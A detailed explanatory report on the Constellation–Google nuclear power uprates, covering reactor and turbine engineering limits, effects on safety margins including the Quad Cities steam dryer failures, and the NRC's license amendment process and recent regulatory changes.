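The 120 percent mark is more a convention than a physical limit. Peach Bottom reached about 122 percent by adding an MUR to its EPU. Two BWRs at Olkiluoto in Finland have reached 125 percent, and Oskarshamn 3 in Sweden has reached 129 percent. EPRI argues that engineers should distinguish true barriers from parts that are merely expensive to change. It cites a Swiss plant whose owner replaced the reactor's recirculation system, which circulates water through the core, during a 194-day outage. Most American owners would have treated that as impossible. A plant that has already had a large uprate, such as Quad Cities,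 may therefore be able to increase its power further than American practice suggests, although its owner would lose a great deal of output during an outage that long.

Limerick's reactors now run at 3,515 MWt, or 107 percent of their original power. If the plant's extra 343 megawatts came entirely from added heat, each reactor would have to reach about 4,035 MWt, or 122.5 percent, slightly beyond Peach Bottom. If new turbines raised efficiency by one percentage point, each would need only about 3,915 MWt, or 119 percent, for the same output. This gives Constellation a strong reason to improve Limerick's turbines, even though the uprate comes mostly from added heat.

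The history of Limerick and LaSalle also suggests that they are in line for EPUs. Their owner planned EPUs at both plants but cancelled them in the early 2010s, as Davis noted at the time. EPRI attributes such cancellations to the large investment required and an uncertain market for nuclear power at a time when natural gas was cheap. The obstacle at these two plants seems to have been the price of electricity, which a 20-year contract with Google addresses.

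### Limits in pressurized water reactors

In a PWR the added heat has to get through the steam generators. Two relations govern it:

heat picked up in the core = coolant flow × specific heat × (hot temperature − cold temperature)

heat crossing the tubes = heat transfer coefficient × tube area × average temperature difference across the tubes

If the coolant flow stays the same, 12 percent more heat warms the water 12 percent more, so a rise of 33 degrees becomes 37. The water then leaves the core closer to boiling, and hotter water tends to corrode the tubes faster.

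The steam generator tubes have a fixed area, so transferring 12 percent more heat requires a temperature difference about 12 percent larger between the two loops. The operator can make the reactor's water hotter or the steam cooler. Cooler steam has lower pressure, and the turbine gets less work from each kilogram. Some of the added heat then goes to waste unless the owner installs steam generators with more tube area.

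Replacing steam generators is a very large job because each one stands inside the containment building and weighs hundreds of tons. EPRI reports that many PWR owners have chosen smaller uprates to avoid this work.

When the NRC reviewed the earlier uprates at Braidwood and Byron, the first reactor at each plant had replacement steam generators and the second still had its original ones, so the owner's analysis had to cover both types. According to the NRC, the coolant flow assumed in the analyses rose from 371,400 to 380,900 gallons per minute, or 2.6 percent, while the reactor's heat output rose by about 5 percent. Each gallon therefore had to carry about 2.5 percent more heat.

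### The equipment outside the reactor

When a reactor produces more heat, every machine between it and the grid has to handle the increase. Steam and feedwater flow rise roughly in proportion to the heat, so a 12 percent extended power uprate (EPU) sends about 12 percent more of both through the plant. Friction in a pipe grows with about the square of the flow, so the pumps have to overcome about 25 percent more friction.

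The high-pressure turbine is usually the first obstacle. Its passages were sized for the original steam flow, and forcing more steam through them would require a higher pressure in the reactor. New blades with wider passages let the extra steam through at the original pressure, which keeps the reactor's operating conditions closer to what they were. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, describes this change as the minimum for any extended power uprate (EPU).

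Depending on the plant, the owner may also have to change:

- the condensate and feedwater pumps, which return water from the condenser, and their motors
- the feedwater heaters, heat exchangers that warm the returning water with steam taken from the turbine
- the moisture separators and reheaters
- the condenser, and sometimes the cooling tower
- the generator's windings and cooling
- the main transformer, which raises the voltage for the grid, and the heavy conductors that connect it to the generator.

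The electrical parts need attention because heating in a conductor rises with the square of the current. A 12 percent increase in current produces about 25 percent more heat in the windings. Larger machines are also heavier, so the floors and foundations under them may need strengthening. According to the NRC, the emergency cooling systems have nearly always had enough capacity already.

Owners don't have to replace everything at once, and the cost rises in steps. Each step comes at what EPRI calls a pinch point, a part that would need significant investment before output could go any higher. In one of EPRI's hypothetical cases, a pump becomes the limit at 106 percent of present power and a heat exchanger at 112 percent. An owner can avoid replacing the pump by stopping just below 106 percent, but after paying for a new one has reason to continue toward 112 percent. The new pump has to be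 large enough for the final power level.

Plants of similar design gain different amounts of power from uprates, partly because their owners have replaced different parts over the decades and left different amounts of spare capacity in the rest. The NRC notes that even supposedly identical reactors on the same site often need separate plans for the same uprate.

### "Turbines, steam generators, and digital control systems"

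In announcing the deal, Peterson Corio wrote that an uprate "modernizes turbines, steam generators, and digital control systems" to raise a reactor's output. The description is right to include turbines, because a typical efficiency upgrade consists entirely of turbine work, and almost every extended power uprate (EPU) needs at least a new high-pressure turbine section.

The term "steam generators" describes this uprate poorly. LaSalle, Quad Cities and Limerick have boiling-water reactors, which have no steam generators, so the term cannot apply to five or six of the 11 reactors. Those reactors probably account for most of the added output. Limerick's 343 megawatts and the roughly 290 estimated for LaSalle and Quad Cities combined make up about 70 percent of the total. In the pressurized-water reactors, steam generators matter mainly because they limit how much output can be raised. The work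 Constellation has described at Braidwood and Byron is on the turbines.

Digital controls are valuable for other reasons. Constellation (2026) announced in January that the NRC had approved a $167 million project to replace major control and protection systems at Limerick. It highlighted reliability, better fault diagnosis and resistance to cyberattacks. Greater reliability does increase the electricity generated over a year: if better controls prevented one three-day shutdown of the example unit, it would generate about 84,000 more megawatt-hours, as much as an extra 10 megawatts running all year. But the unit's maximum output would not change, and the 890 megawatts in Google's contract are additions to the reactors' maximum output.

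Controls and instruments play a supporting part in any increase in heat because operators need new settings for alarms and automatic shutdowns. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, published a report on their role in uprates. The ultrasonic flow meter is the only digital instrument that directly raises a reactor's permitted output, and at most of these plants the present output already includes that gain.

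In a stretch or extended power uprate, the added energy comes from fuel, which the description leaves out. "Modernizes" suggests that the plants will mainly waste less of the heat they already produce, which is a fair description of the turbine project at Braidwood and Byron. At Limerick, however, about three-quarters of the gain would come from running the reactors at higher power, even if efficiency rose by a full percentage point. If LaSalle's uprate is similar, more than half of Google's 890 megawatts will come from splitting more uranium.

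## What a power increase does to safety margins

Running Limerick or LaSalle at a higher power would bring the worst accident in each plant's safety analysis closer to the NRC's limits. The remaining distance is the safety margin:

safety margin = regulatory limit − worst case in the accident analysis

NRC rules limit the metal tubes that hold the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius) in an accident where a broken pipe drains the reactor. If an owner calculates a worst case of 1,900 degrees, the margin is 300 degrees. If an uprate raises the worst case to 1,950, the margin shrinks to 250 and the plant still complies.

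Regulators set such limits short of the point where equipment fails, which leaves a further reserve beyond the limit. The IAEA's *Implications of power uprates on safety margins of nuclear power plants* (2004) calls that reserve the "safety margin" and the distance defined above the "licensing margin." It says the licensing margin can shrink to zero without making the plant less safe as long as the calculation is accurate, and much of the argument over uprates is about that accuracy.

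Operating margin is the gap between a plant's normal conditions and its operating limits. A reactor with too little of it shuts down more often, which costs money but doesn't make the worst accident more severe. The probability of an accident is also separate from its severity. An extra emergency generator, for example, makes fuel damage less likely but doesn't necessarily change the peak temperature in the accident the owner analyzed.

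### What more heat changes

After a shutdown, the fuel keeps producing decay heat, which starts at about 6 percent of the reactor's previous power and falls to a little over 1 percent within an hour. A 12 percent EPU raises decay heat by about 12 percent. In a 3,500 MWt reactor, the decay heat an hour after shutdown would go from about 40 megawatts to about 45. If boiling water had to remove all of it, the emergency pumps would need to supply about 20 kilograms of water per second instead of 18.

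Operators also have less time to act. Water that used to take 30 minutes to boil away would last about 27. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of outside experts, assessed the change in *Core Power Uprates for Dresden Nuclear Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2001), a letter that also covers Quad Cities. The committee expected slight increases in risk from the added decay heat and from the shorter time available in events such as the control rods failing to go in.

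The peak fuel temperature in an accident may change less, at least in a boiling-water reactor, because it depends heavily on the hottest fuel bundles, which stay within their old limits. The committee called the effects on Quad Cities' design-basis accidents, the ones a plant must be built to withstand, "relatively minor." The reactor's pressure, temperature and amount of water would hardly change.

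The containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, has to absorb the added decay heat. In a BWR, much of this heat goes into the suppression pool, a large body of water that condenses steam escaping from the reactor. If the pool starts at 35 degrees Celsius and peaks at 85 in the worst accident, 12 percent more heat would raise the peak to about 91. A warmer pool raises the pressure in the containment and makes the water more likely to boil inside the emergency pumps that draw on it.

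A power increase also makes steam and feedwater flow faster in everyday operation. The force they exert on anything in their path and the friction in the pipes both rise with roughly the square of their speed. Fast-moving water can also thin steel pipes by removing their protective oxide layer. Owners manage this by measuring the pipe walls and replacing thin sections.

When the advisory committee endorsed the Quad Cities uprate, its main concern about flow was pipe wear. The NRC transcript of a 2004 meeting records committee member John Sieber recalling that the committee had thought much less about vibration and cracking.

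### The steam dryer failures at Quad Cities

On December 21, 2001, the NRC allowed Exelon, then the parent company of Constellation's nuclear business, to raise each Quad Cities reactor from 2,511 to 2,957 MWt, an increase of about 18 percent. Steam flow rose roughly in proportion. Because force increases with the square of the steam's speed, the force on parts in its path rose by nearly 40 percent. One of those parts was the steam dryer, which removes water droplets from the steam. The dryer performs no safety function, but it has to stay in one piece because a loose fragment could jam a valve or damage a pump needed for safety.

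Unit 2 restarted in March 2002. According to the NRC's special inspection report (2003), water made up about 0.03 percent of the steam leaving the reactor until early June, when it jumped to 0.30 percent. It reached 0.74 percent on June 20, and Exelon returned the reactor to its old power limit. Three weeks later the flows in the steam lines diverged, and Exelon shut the unit down. A quarter-inch-thick cover plate on the dryer had broken, and pieces had traveled as far as a valve at the turbine.

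Exelon installed plates twice as thick, but a different part of the same dryer cracked the following year. Unit 1's dryer failed a few months after that.

| Reactor | Return to old power limit | Shutdown | Restart | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | June 20, 2002 | July 11, 2002 | July 21, 2002 | Broken cover plate |
| Unit 2 | May 28, 2003 | June 11, 2003 | June 28, 2003 | Long crack in the outer hood, broken internal braces |
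| Unit 1 | November 3, 2003 | November 12, 2003 | November 29, 2003 | Cracked outer hood with a piece missing |

NRC inspectors reported that the 2003 crack in Unit 2 was 9 feet long, while a later NRC information notice (2004) put it at about 90 inches, or 7.5 feet. The piece missing from Unit 1 measured about 6.5 by 9 inches and was half an inch thick. Exelon searched for it but could not find it. Marks on a pump that circulates water through the core suggested that the metal had passed through the pump, and Exelon concluded that it had settled at the bottom of the reactor vessel.

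The three shutdowns lasted about 44 days, and the reactors spent about another 44 days at their old power limit. Unit 2 produced about 912 MWe soon after the uprate and 805 at the old limit. At those rates, the failures reduced output by roughly 1.1 million megawatt-hours, which is about what one reactor's uprate would add in 14 months. The estimate leaves out the repair bills, the replacement dryers and any later periods at reduced power.

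### Why the dryers broke

Exelon first said the cover plate broke because pulses in the steam matched its natural frequency, the rate at which a part vibrates most easily, and the repeated bending cracked the metal. The thicker plate had a different natural frequency and did not crack. But the pulses continued, and the outer hood cracked.

Engineers later found that an important source of the pulses was in the main steam lines. Short pipes branch off these lines and end at closed relief valves. Steam flowing past the opening of a branch can produce a loud, steady tone, as blowing across the top of a bottle does. John Hosler, an industry expert interviewed for Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating*, called this effect, known as acoustic resonance, the primary cause of the industry's significant dryer problems.

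Two frequencies have to match for a strong tone:

tone of the branch ≈ speed of sound / (4 × branch length)

rate of eddies at its mouth ≈ 0.4 × steam speed / width of the mouth

Suppose a branch is 0.8 meters long and 0.15 meters wide, and sound travels through the steam at 490 meters per second. The branch then resonates at about 153 cycles per second. Steam moving past it at 51 meters per second produces 136 eddies per second, but at 57 meters per second it produces about 152, and the branch resonates. In this example, a 12 percent increase in flow would be enough to make a quiet steam line shake the dryer. Decades of trouble-free operation at a lower power can therefore be a poor guide to what happens after an uprate.

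The two reactors had run for almost 30 years at lower power, then suffered three dryer failures in less than two years, which is strong evidence that the uprate was responsible. But the NRC couldn't rule out that Unit 2's dryer had started cracking before 2002, because it had not required owners to inspect dryers.

Exelon planned to replace both dryers, and by December 2005 General Electric engineers had calculated the stresses on the new ones (Wellstein and Waal, *Quad Cities Units 1 and 2 Replacement Steam Dryer Analysis*, 2005). In 2006 Exelon also attached damping chambers to the relief-valve branches, which reduced the resonance at its source.

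### What the NRC and industry changed

General Electric, which designed the reactors, sent owners advice on monitoring and inspecting steam dryers in August 2002 and expanded it in September 2003. A group of boiling water reactor owners commissioned inspection guidelines. The NRC's notices about the failures alerted other owners but required no action.

Exelon promised the NRC in June 2003 that it would watch for early signs of damage, including by checking the moisture in the steam every day (Exelon, *Additional Information Regarding NRC Safety Evaluation Revision for Dresden and Quad Cities*). The NRC (2004) made further inspections and formally acknowledged the company's commitments on long-term operation at the higher power. It had also issued a review standard for extended power uprates in December 2003, which the advisory committee had recommended two years earlier.

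According to Hosler, the NRC now requires detailed analysis and testing of the steam dryer before any uprate above 2 percent. Constellation would have to meet that requirement at Limerick, and also at LaSalle if it plans an extended power uprate there.

### Old equipment and hidden damage

David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, made the critics' case in *Snap, Crackle, & Pop* (2004). He argued that EPU, short for "extended power uprate," really stood for "Experimental Power Uprate," because Exelon and the NRC were learning what higher steam flow would do by trying it on reactors that were already 30 years old.

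Lochbaum's most serious example was a relief valve, which releases steam from the reactor. During the Unit 1 shutdown, workers found that vibration had broken a small line on the valve, which would have kept it from opening as required in an accident. The license allowed the reactor to run for 14 days in that condition, and it had run for nearly 110. Lochbaum asked what other emergency equipment might be damaged without anyone knowing, since some of it operates only in an accident.

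The NRC accepted part of this in its January 2004 notice, acknowledging that it and the owners had paid less attention to non-safety equipment, and to the smaller parts of safety equipment, when preparing for uprates. The agency added that a reactor at higher power might depend more on its relief valves, the equipment that the vibration had damaged.

The NRC did not accept that the dryer failures had endangered the public, and it considered it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown. A General Electric panel examined 37 parts of the dryer and rated the risk from their failure as low. NRC inspectors found that result reasonable, though not rigorous.

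The inspectors' other findings partly support Lochbaum's complaint that Exelon did not understand the problem. Exelon had kept Unit 2 running in May 2003 based on an evaluation that overlooked the possibility that a dryer could break up during an accident. The evaluation assumed that the earlier repair made large loose pieces unlikely, while engineers at Exelon's headquarters thought a new kind of failure might be under way. After the 2003 repair, Unit 2 ran at uprated power for about eight months before workers found new cracks, according to the NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon on Quad Cities Unit 2* (2004). Lochbaum noted that some of the cracks were in plates Exelon had added during that repair.

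Age will matter more in the Google uprates, because every reactor at Limerick and LaSalle will be at least 40 years old by 2030. Owners manage aging by inspecting and replacing parts, and in 2001 the advisory committee was satisfied that Quad Cities had adequate programs for this. Those programs covered the kinds of wear engineers expected, but the dryers failed in a way engineers had not anticipated. The new testing requirement is therefore a better answer to Lochbaum than the aging programs are.

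### Relying on containment pressure

The advisory committee's own long-running objection concerns the emergency pumps. If the water entering a pump is too hot for its pressure, it boils into bubbles that collapse further inside, damaging the pump and reducing its flow. Engineers check for this with the available suction head, which expresses pressure as a height of water:

available head = pressure on the pool + height of the pool above the pump − friction losses − vapor pressure of the water

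Take the pool that peaks at 85 degrees Celsius before an EPU and 91 degrees after it. Suppose its surface is 4 meters above the pump, friction costs 1.5 meters, and the containment is at ordinary atmospheric pressure:

before: 10.7 + 4.0 − 1.5 − 6.1 = 7.1 meters

after: 10.7 + 4.0 − 1.5 − 7.7 = 5.5 meters

A pump that needs 6.5 meters of suction head would have enough before the uprate and be a meter short after it. But the accident would also fill the containment with steam and hot gas, raising the pressure on the pool. An additional tenth of an atmosphere would make up the missing meter. Counting on this pressure is called taking credit for containment accident pressure.

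The committee objects to relying on containment pressure to keep the pumps working because it makes one safety barrier depend on another. The containment is meant to hold radioactive material if the fuel fails. If the pumps need containment pressure, a large enough leak in the containment could cause them to fail and the fuel to overheat, leaving the leaking containment as the last barrier between the fuel and the public.

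In the late 1960s, members of the committee questioned whether safety analyses should count the extra containment pressure an accident creates, and in 1970 federal regulators issued guidance against counting it. They didn't apply the guidance to plants already licensed to count the pressure, and the NRC later approved more exceptions. According to the NRC's *The Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Reactor Safety Analysis*, 19 of the country's BWRs and 60 of its 69 PWRs relied on the pressure by 2011. Most of the PWRs counted only the pressure of the steam, not that of the heated air.

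*Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Analyzing Emergency Core Cooling System* (Borchardt, 2011) set out the remaining disagreements for the NRC's commissioners. Borchardt, who headed the agency's staff, agreed that the practice could weaken the independence of the barriers, but noted that no regulation requires them to be independent. The staff argued mainly that the containment is very unlikely to leak badly. In 217 leak tests at American reactors, nobody had found a leak large enough to cause a major early release of radioactivity. Scale models had failed only at two to five times their design pressure.

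The calculations are also pessimistic. Owners typically assume that the reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power, that the pool started at its warmest permitted temperature, and that the most damaging single equipment failure occurs. In a real accident, the pumps should therefore depend less on containment pressure than the analysis indicates.

The committee wanted each owner to calculate the added risk for its own plant, including the risk from fires and earthquakes. The staff had studied one type of BWR and found a very small increase, but the committee noted that the study left out fires, earthquakes and operators' actions. The committee also wanted owners to show, before they took the credit, that changing their equipment was impracticable. The staff replied that it judges whether a proposal is safe, not whether the owner could have done something else.

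The commissioners sided with the staff in 2011. According to NRC slides, they also told them to apply guidance, prompted by the committee, requiring owners to account for uncertainty in the pump calculations. The guidance applies when an owner changes those calculations, which an EPU usually requires. The committee maintained its objection, and in 2014 it told the NRC that the staff's position on a new PWR design had not resolved its concerns. The NRC now considers the matter settled for uprates, and Nakanishi's *Power Uprate Review Readiness* lists it among the technical issues the agency has resolved.

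The staff and the committee disagreed mainly about how much to rely on a barrier that seldom fails, and less about the facts. The staff's evidence suggests that a large leak is improbable, but safety would still depend on the barrier, which was the committee's objection.

Among the BWRs in Google's deal, this matters most for Quad Cities. All 19 BWRs that took the credit in 2011 had the Mark I containment, General Electric's oldest type still in use, as does Quad Cities. LaSalle and Limerick have the later Mark II, so they weren't relying on the pressure then. Their applications will show whether Constellation can avoid relying on it at higher power, perhaps by improving the pumps or the equipment that cools the pool.

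### Many changes at once

An uprate is often one of several changes to a plant. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007), experts from regulators and research institutes in 15 countries addressed the concern that uprates, longer plant lives and more intensive use of fuel could together erode margins by more than the sum of their separate effects. A plant might still meet every rule despite this erosion, because each rule covers only a limited set of accidents. The experts proposed calculating margins for a much wider range of accidents and combining the results with each accident's probability. Hess (2014), in *A Perspective on the Use of Risk Informed Safety Margin Characterization*, applied this kind of approach to hypothetical extended power uprates at a pressurized water reactor that loses its feedwater and a boiling water reactor that loses its power supply.

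Owners are still combining uprates with other changes. Nakanishi, an NRC licensing manager, describes uprate applications that include new fuel designs, longer operating cycles or a wider permitted range of power and flow. He presents this as a way to save review time. It may also benefit safety, since the owner can analyze the plant as it will actually run.

The number of plants applying at once also raises a concern about the reviewers. The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists 32 applications from 2026 to 2032, half of them in 2027. The agency handled a similar rush in 2001, when it approved 22 uprates, including those at Quad Cities. The advisory committee found the Quad Cities review thorough enough but poorly documented, because the staff often summarized the owner's analysis and simply called it "acceptable."

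One committee member, Stephen Rosen, also wanted Exelon to test how the whole plant responded to sudden events, such as the generator losing its connection to the grid. Exelon argued that earlier tests were enough and that it should avoid unnecessary shocks to the plant. Rosen's tests would have been a sensible check on the emergency response but probably would not have prevented the dryer failures, which took weeks or months of vibration to develop.

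The NRC staff now proposes to give each part of an application a minimal, limited or comprehensive review. This is a reasonable response to the workload because it would leave reviewers more time for the most important questions, but someone has to recognize those questions beforehand. In 2001, reviewers could easily have given a steam dryer only a minimal review because it has no safety function.

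### The record since Quad Cities

Hosler said the industry had seen nothing comparable since the Quad Cities failures. Dryers have cracked at other plants, but mostly from stress corrosion, which happens with or without uprates. Significant cracking from vibration is rare.

American reactors still produce more than 90 percent of what they would if they ran at full power all year, as Craig Piercy wrote in Nuclear News in May 2026, and most of them have had at least one uprate. This is good evidence that uprated reactors are reliable, but much weaker evidence that their accident analyses are right, because no American power reactor has had an accident that melted fuel since Three Mile Island in 1979.

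Koroush Shirvan, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, similarly said in Plumer and Elliott's *A New Trend in Nuclear Energy* (2026), a New York Times article on the current uprates, that confidence in the plants' safety is high but that some plants have run into operating difficulties after uprates. More wear can mean more shutdowns for maintenance, which reduces the benefit. At Limerick, each reactor would have to stand idle for about six more weeks every year to lose the extra electricity from its planned 172 MWe increase.

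## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves a power increase

Constellation can install a better turbine at Byron largely on its own authority, but it may not draw more heat from Limerick's reactors until the NRC changes their licenses. A reactor's maximum thermal power appears in both its operating license and its technical specifications, the binding operating rules attached to the license. The NRC's *Power Uprates* explains that an owner needs the agency's approval to change either document. The rules for obtaining that approval are in sections 50.90 to 50.92 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR).

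An efficiency upgrade leaves the licensed heat unchanged, so an owner can usually make one under a different rule, 10 CFR 50.59. Under this rule owners may change a plant without advance approval unless the change fails one of several tests. The owner has to apply for an amendment if the change would:

- alter the technical specifications
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or a failure of safety equipment
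- make possible a kind of accident that the plant's safety report doesn't cover
- take a barrier against radioactivity, such as the metal around the fuel, past its design limit
- replace a method of analysis that the safety report describes.

For a new turbine, engineers might ask whether a rotor that broke at full speed could throw pieces into safety equipment. If the new rotor is no more likely to break than the old one, the company records its reasoning and goes ahead. NRC inspectors can review that reasoning later.

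### How much of the 890 megawatts needs an amendment

The turbine project at Braidwood and Byron, which probably supplies 158 of the 890 megawatts, should not need an amendment to the power limit. New turbines at Limerick, LaSalle and Salem might supply up to about 190 more. Constellation can deliver the remaining megawatts, roughly 550 to 730, or 60 to 80 percent of what Google is buying, only if the NRC allows the reactors to produce more heat. The range is wide because Constellation hasn't said how much of each plant's gain will come from turbines.

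One project can use both routes. Constellation could install more efficient turbines at Limerick under 10 CFR 50.59, sell the extra electricity, and raise reactor power once the NRC grants the license amendment. But it would have to size the turbines for the final steam flow, so it would spend much of the money before knowing the NRC's decision. The NRC has approved many uprates, so a delay is probably a larger risk than a refusal.

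### Who applies, and for which class

The company that operates a reactor files the application. PSEG operates Salem, and the NRC's March 2026 list of expected applications includes SPU requests from PSEG for both reactors there. Constellation has therefore promised Google 97 megawatts from a plant where another company must apply for the uprate. PSEG's plans also make it more likely that the one reactor missing from Google's deal is in Illinois.

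Constellation files applications for the plants it operates, including Quad Cities, which MidAmerican partly owns. The list has 12 entries for Constellation, some of which may be for plants outside the Google deal, and all the plant names are withheld. Owners report their plans voluntarily, and the NRC asked them to say whether it could publish the details.

An uprate's class affects how closely the NRC examines it and how long the agency plans to take. Under the NRC's *Power Uprate Process* (2019), the staff's working procedure, an SPU typically takes a reactor up to 7 percent above its original licensed power, including any earlier stretch increases. Byron, Braidwood, LaSalle and Limerick have each used about 5 percentage points of that, so the NRC would probably treat even a small further increase of 5 percent at Byron as an EPU. Constellation's 12 entries fit this reading, with five EPUs,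 seven MURs and no SPUs.

### From first meeting to decision

If Constellation applied for an EPU at Limerick, its engineers would start by meeting with the NRC staff, perhaps several times. The staff's procedure encourages these meetings, especially for EPUs, and recommends focusing on anything new or more complicated than in previously approved uprates. Reviewers may also look at a draft application. The NRC says the public can attend the meetings except when the company discusses proprietary information.

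The application is a license amendment request in which the owner proposes new wording for the license and technical specifications, describes the equipment changes, and presents accident analyses at the higher power. An MUR application can be much shorter, because the owner usually only has to show that the existing accident analyses still cover the new limit.

Under 10 CFR 50.91, the company must also analyze whether its request involves a "significant hazards consideration." Under 50.92, it does if the change would significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already analyzed, could create a new or different kind of accident, or would significantly reduce a margin of safety. If none of these applies, the NRC can issue the amendment before any hearing. The company also sends a copy of its request to the state, in this case Pennsylvania, which the NRC consults.

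The staff then check whether the application is complete enough to review. The 2019 procedure lists missing information and linked amendments as recurring problems at this stage. A linked amendment is a request that depends on the outcome of another request still under review.

If the staff accept the application, the NRC publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. People then have 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a body of judges within the NRC, decides whether to grant a hearing. To get one, a person must show that the uprate could affect them and must dispute something specific in the application.

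Specialists in subjects such as fuel, containment and electrical equipment examine the application at the same time. They send the company written questions, and the company's answers become supplements to the application, according to the NRC's *Stretch Uprates for Pressurized Water Reactors*. This exchange can take up much of a review, and even Limerick's small MUR needed 11 supplements.

Each group of specialists writes its part of the safety evaluation, the document in which the NRC explains why it considers the change safe. For an MUR, some groups leave their parts to the project manager, who checks that the old analyses still apply. For an EPU, the staff always formally evaluate the change in risk. Under the 2019 procedure, the staff also send the draft to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards whenever an uprate other than an MUR takes a reactor more than 7 percent above its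 original power, as Limerick's would.

The NRC staff conduct the environmental review at the same time. For an extended power uprate, they typically publish a draft environmental assessment, take comments for 30 days and then complete the assessment. At Limerick, it would include the effects of releasing more heat.

When the staff finish their review, they issue the amendment with the safety evaluation and announce the decision. They can do this while a hearing is still under way, so opponents may get a hearing without delaying the uprate. The operator then raises the power in steps, checking the equipment at each one.

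### An amendment that adds no power

In January 2026, Constellation (2026) announced that the NRC had approved an amendment for Limerick's digital control project. The approval did not cover the uprate Constellation planned there, and the reactors' power limits have not changed.

The new equipment includes systems that shut the reactor down in an emergency, and digital versions can fail in ways the old analog ones could not. For example, a single software error could disable several channels that are supposed to back each other up. Such changes are hard to make under 10 CFR 50.59, even though they do not change the reactor's power.

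Constellation calls the project the first large-scale demonstration of a digital safety system upgrade at an operating American plant. The company will install the equipment in phases during refueling outages. The approval may help the uprate indirectly, because Constellation's engineers and the NRC's reviewers have recently worked through Limerick's protection systems together. But the uprate still needs its own application, with new accident analyses.

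### Past reviews and the new targets

In May 2024 the NRC told the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, that it would aim to review an EPU in 12 months, an SPU in 9 and an MUR in 6. Several past reviews took far longer. Some of the times below come from *Analytical and Review Efficiencies for Power Uprate Submittals* (Sarikaya, 2025), a presentation by a Constellation engineer. The times for Monticello, Byron and Braidwood run from the filing dates in the NRC's *Pending Applications for Power Uprates* to the agency's approvals.

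| Plant | Class | Year of approval | Review time (months) | Present target (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick | MUR | 2011 | just over 12 | 6 |
| Byron and Braidwood | MUR | 2014 | 31 | 6 |
| Peach Bottom | MUR | 2017 | 9 | 6 |
| Nine Mile Point 2, New York | EPU | 2011 | 31 | 12 |
| Monticello, Minnesota | EPU | 2013 | 61 | 12 |
| Peach Bottom | EPU | 2014 | 23 | 12 |

None of these reviews would have met the new target, and the quickest EPU review took almost twice as long as the target allows. But the table isn't a representative sample, and Monticello's five-year review probably makes approval look harder than it is. Its owner applied while the NRC and its advisory committee were still arguing about containment pressure, a question that no longer delays new applicants.

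The reviews also took a great deal of staff time. A chart of past reviews that Nakanishi presented has a scale reaching 14,000 hours, which suggests that the largest took more than 10,000, or five or six people working full time for a year. Separate reviews of that size for 20 reactors would require more than 100 people for a year, although two reactors at one plant usually share an application.

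The NRC has approved 172 uprates since 1977, counting each reactor separately. *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities* (Fidlow, 2026), a report that the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy prepared for Idaho National Laboratory, counts 73 MURs, 65 SPUs and 34 EPUs. The EPUs are a fifth of the approvals but account for half of the roughly 8,000 MWe added by all uprates.

Most of this experience is old, though. According to the NRC, it last approved an EPU in August 2017, at Browns Ferry in Alabama, and an SPU in August 2008, at Millstone 3. The latest MUR approval was in November 2021. PSEG's request for Salem may lead to the first SPU approval in almost two decades. The 2019 procedure has no separate guidance for SPUs and refers reviewers to old approvals and the standard for EPUs.

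### The 2025 orders and what followed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025, a year after the NRC had set its targets. The order directed the agency to rewrite its regulations and guidance and to decide on applications faster. It also called for caps on the fees the agency charges applicants, and the NRC planned to propose these caps in 2026. The NRC charges for reviews by the hour, so it would have to cover any cost above the cap.

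NRC staff and industry representatives met on December 11 and 12, 2025, to discuss how to review uprates under the order. The staff presented draft guidance for sorting the topics in each application into the three levels of review, which they call "bins." Cusumano, in *Graded Approach to Power Uprate Reviews*, an NRC staff presentation, lists what they consider:

- whether the uprate changes a system's design, analysis or operation
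- how important the system is to the plant's risk
- how much margin the uprate uses up, and how near the result is to a regulatory limit
- whether it weakens defense in depth, the practice of having several independent protections.

At Limerick, for example, this could mean reviewing the suppression pool in detail, because an EPU would make it warmer in an accident, and quickly checking a system that the extra heat hardly affects.

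The meetings also covered applications that depend on one another. Owners seeking an EPU at a BWR often also request a wider permitted range of power and flow, and they used to make the two requests one after the other. At Nine Mile Point 2, the NRC spent 53 months on the two reviews, 31 on the EPU and 22 on the operating range. If it had reviewed them together and the EPU had still taken the longest, both could have been ready in 31 months.

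The industry proposed letting an owner put several changes in one application or file separate applications whose reviews overlap, according to NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*. NEI, which has an interest in faster approvals, expects this to bring uprates into service years sooner and says the NRC staff confirmed that the approach met their expectations. Six years earlier, the staff's procedure had described linked amendments as a source of trouble. When reviews overlap, a problem in one application can hold up the others.

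One conclusion from the meetings may influence the design of Limerick's uprate. A BWR owner who combines an uprate with the wider operating range can avoid analyzing fuel fragmentation, in which heavily used fuel crumbles and escapes through burst cladding during an accident. To qualify, the owner must stay below 122 percent of the reactor's original power, keep the existing type of fuel and observe a limit on how heavily it is used.

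Limerick would slightly exceed 122 percent if its entire power increase came from extra heat. Better turbines could keep it below that level and spare Constellation an extra safety analysis. LaSalle would need at most about 119 percent by the same kind of estimate.

NEI also reports that the staff expect the advisory committee not to review most uprates. The committee might still review the first applications and any with unusual features. There is a good chance it will review one from Constellation, because the only EPU application the NRC lists individually for 2026 is one of Constellation's.

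The new guidance was still a draft in the spring. The agenda for the NRC's May 28 *Public Meeting to Discuss Power Uprate Review Efficiencies* (2026) includes proposed revisions to the procedure and trials of the sorting method on one pressurized-water reactor and one boiling-water reactor.

### Proposed rules from July 2026

On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor licensing rules. Two parts of the proposal concern 10 CFR 50.59. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, owners could use calculated probabilities of core damage and of a large radioactive release to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. They could also adopt new methods of analysis without individual approval if they followed an NRC-approved program for checking such methods.

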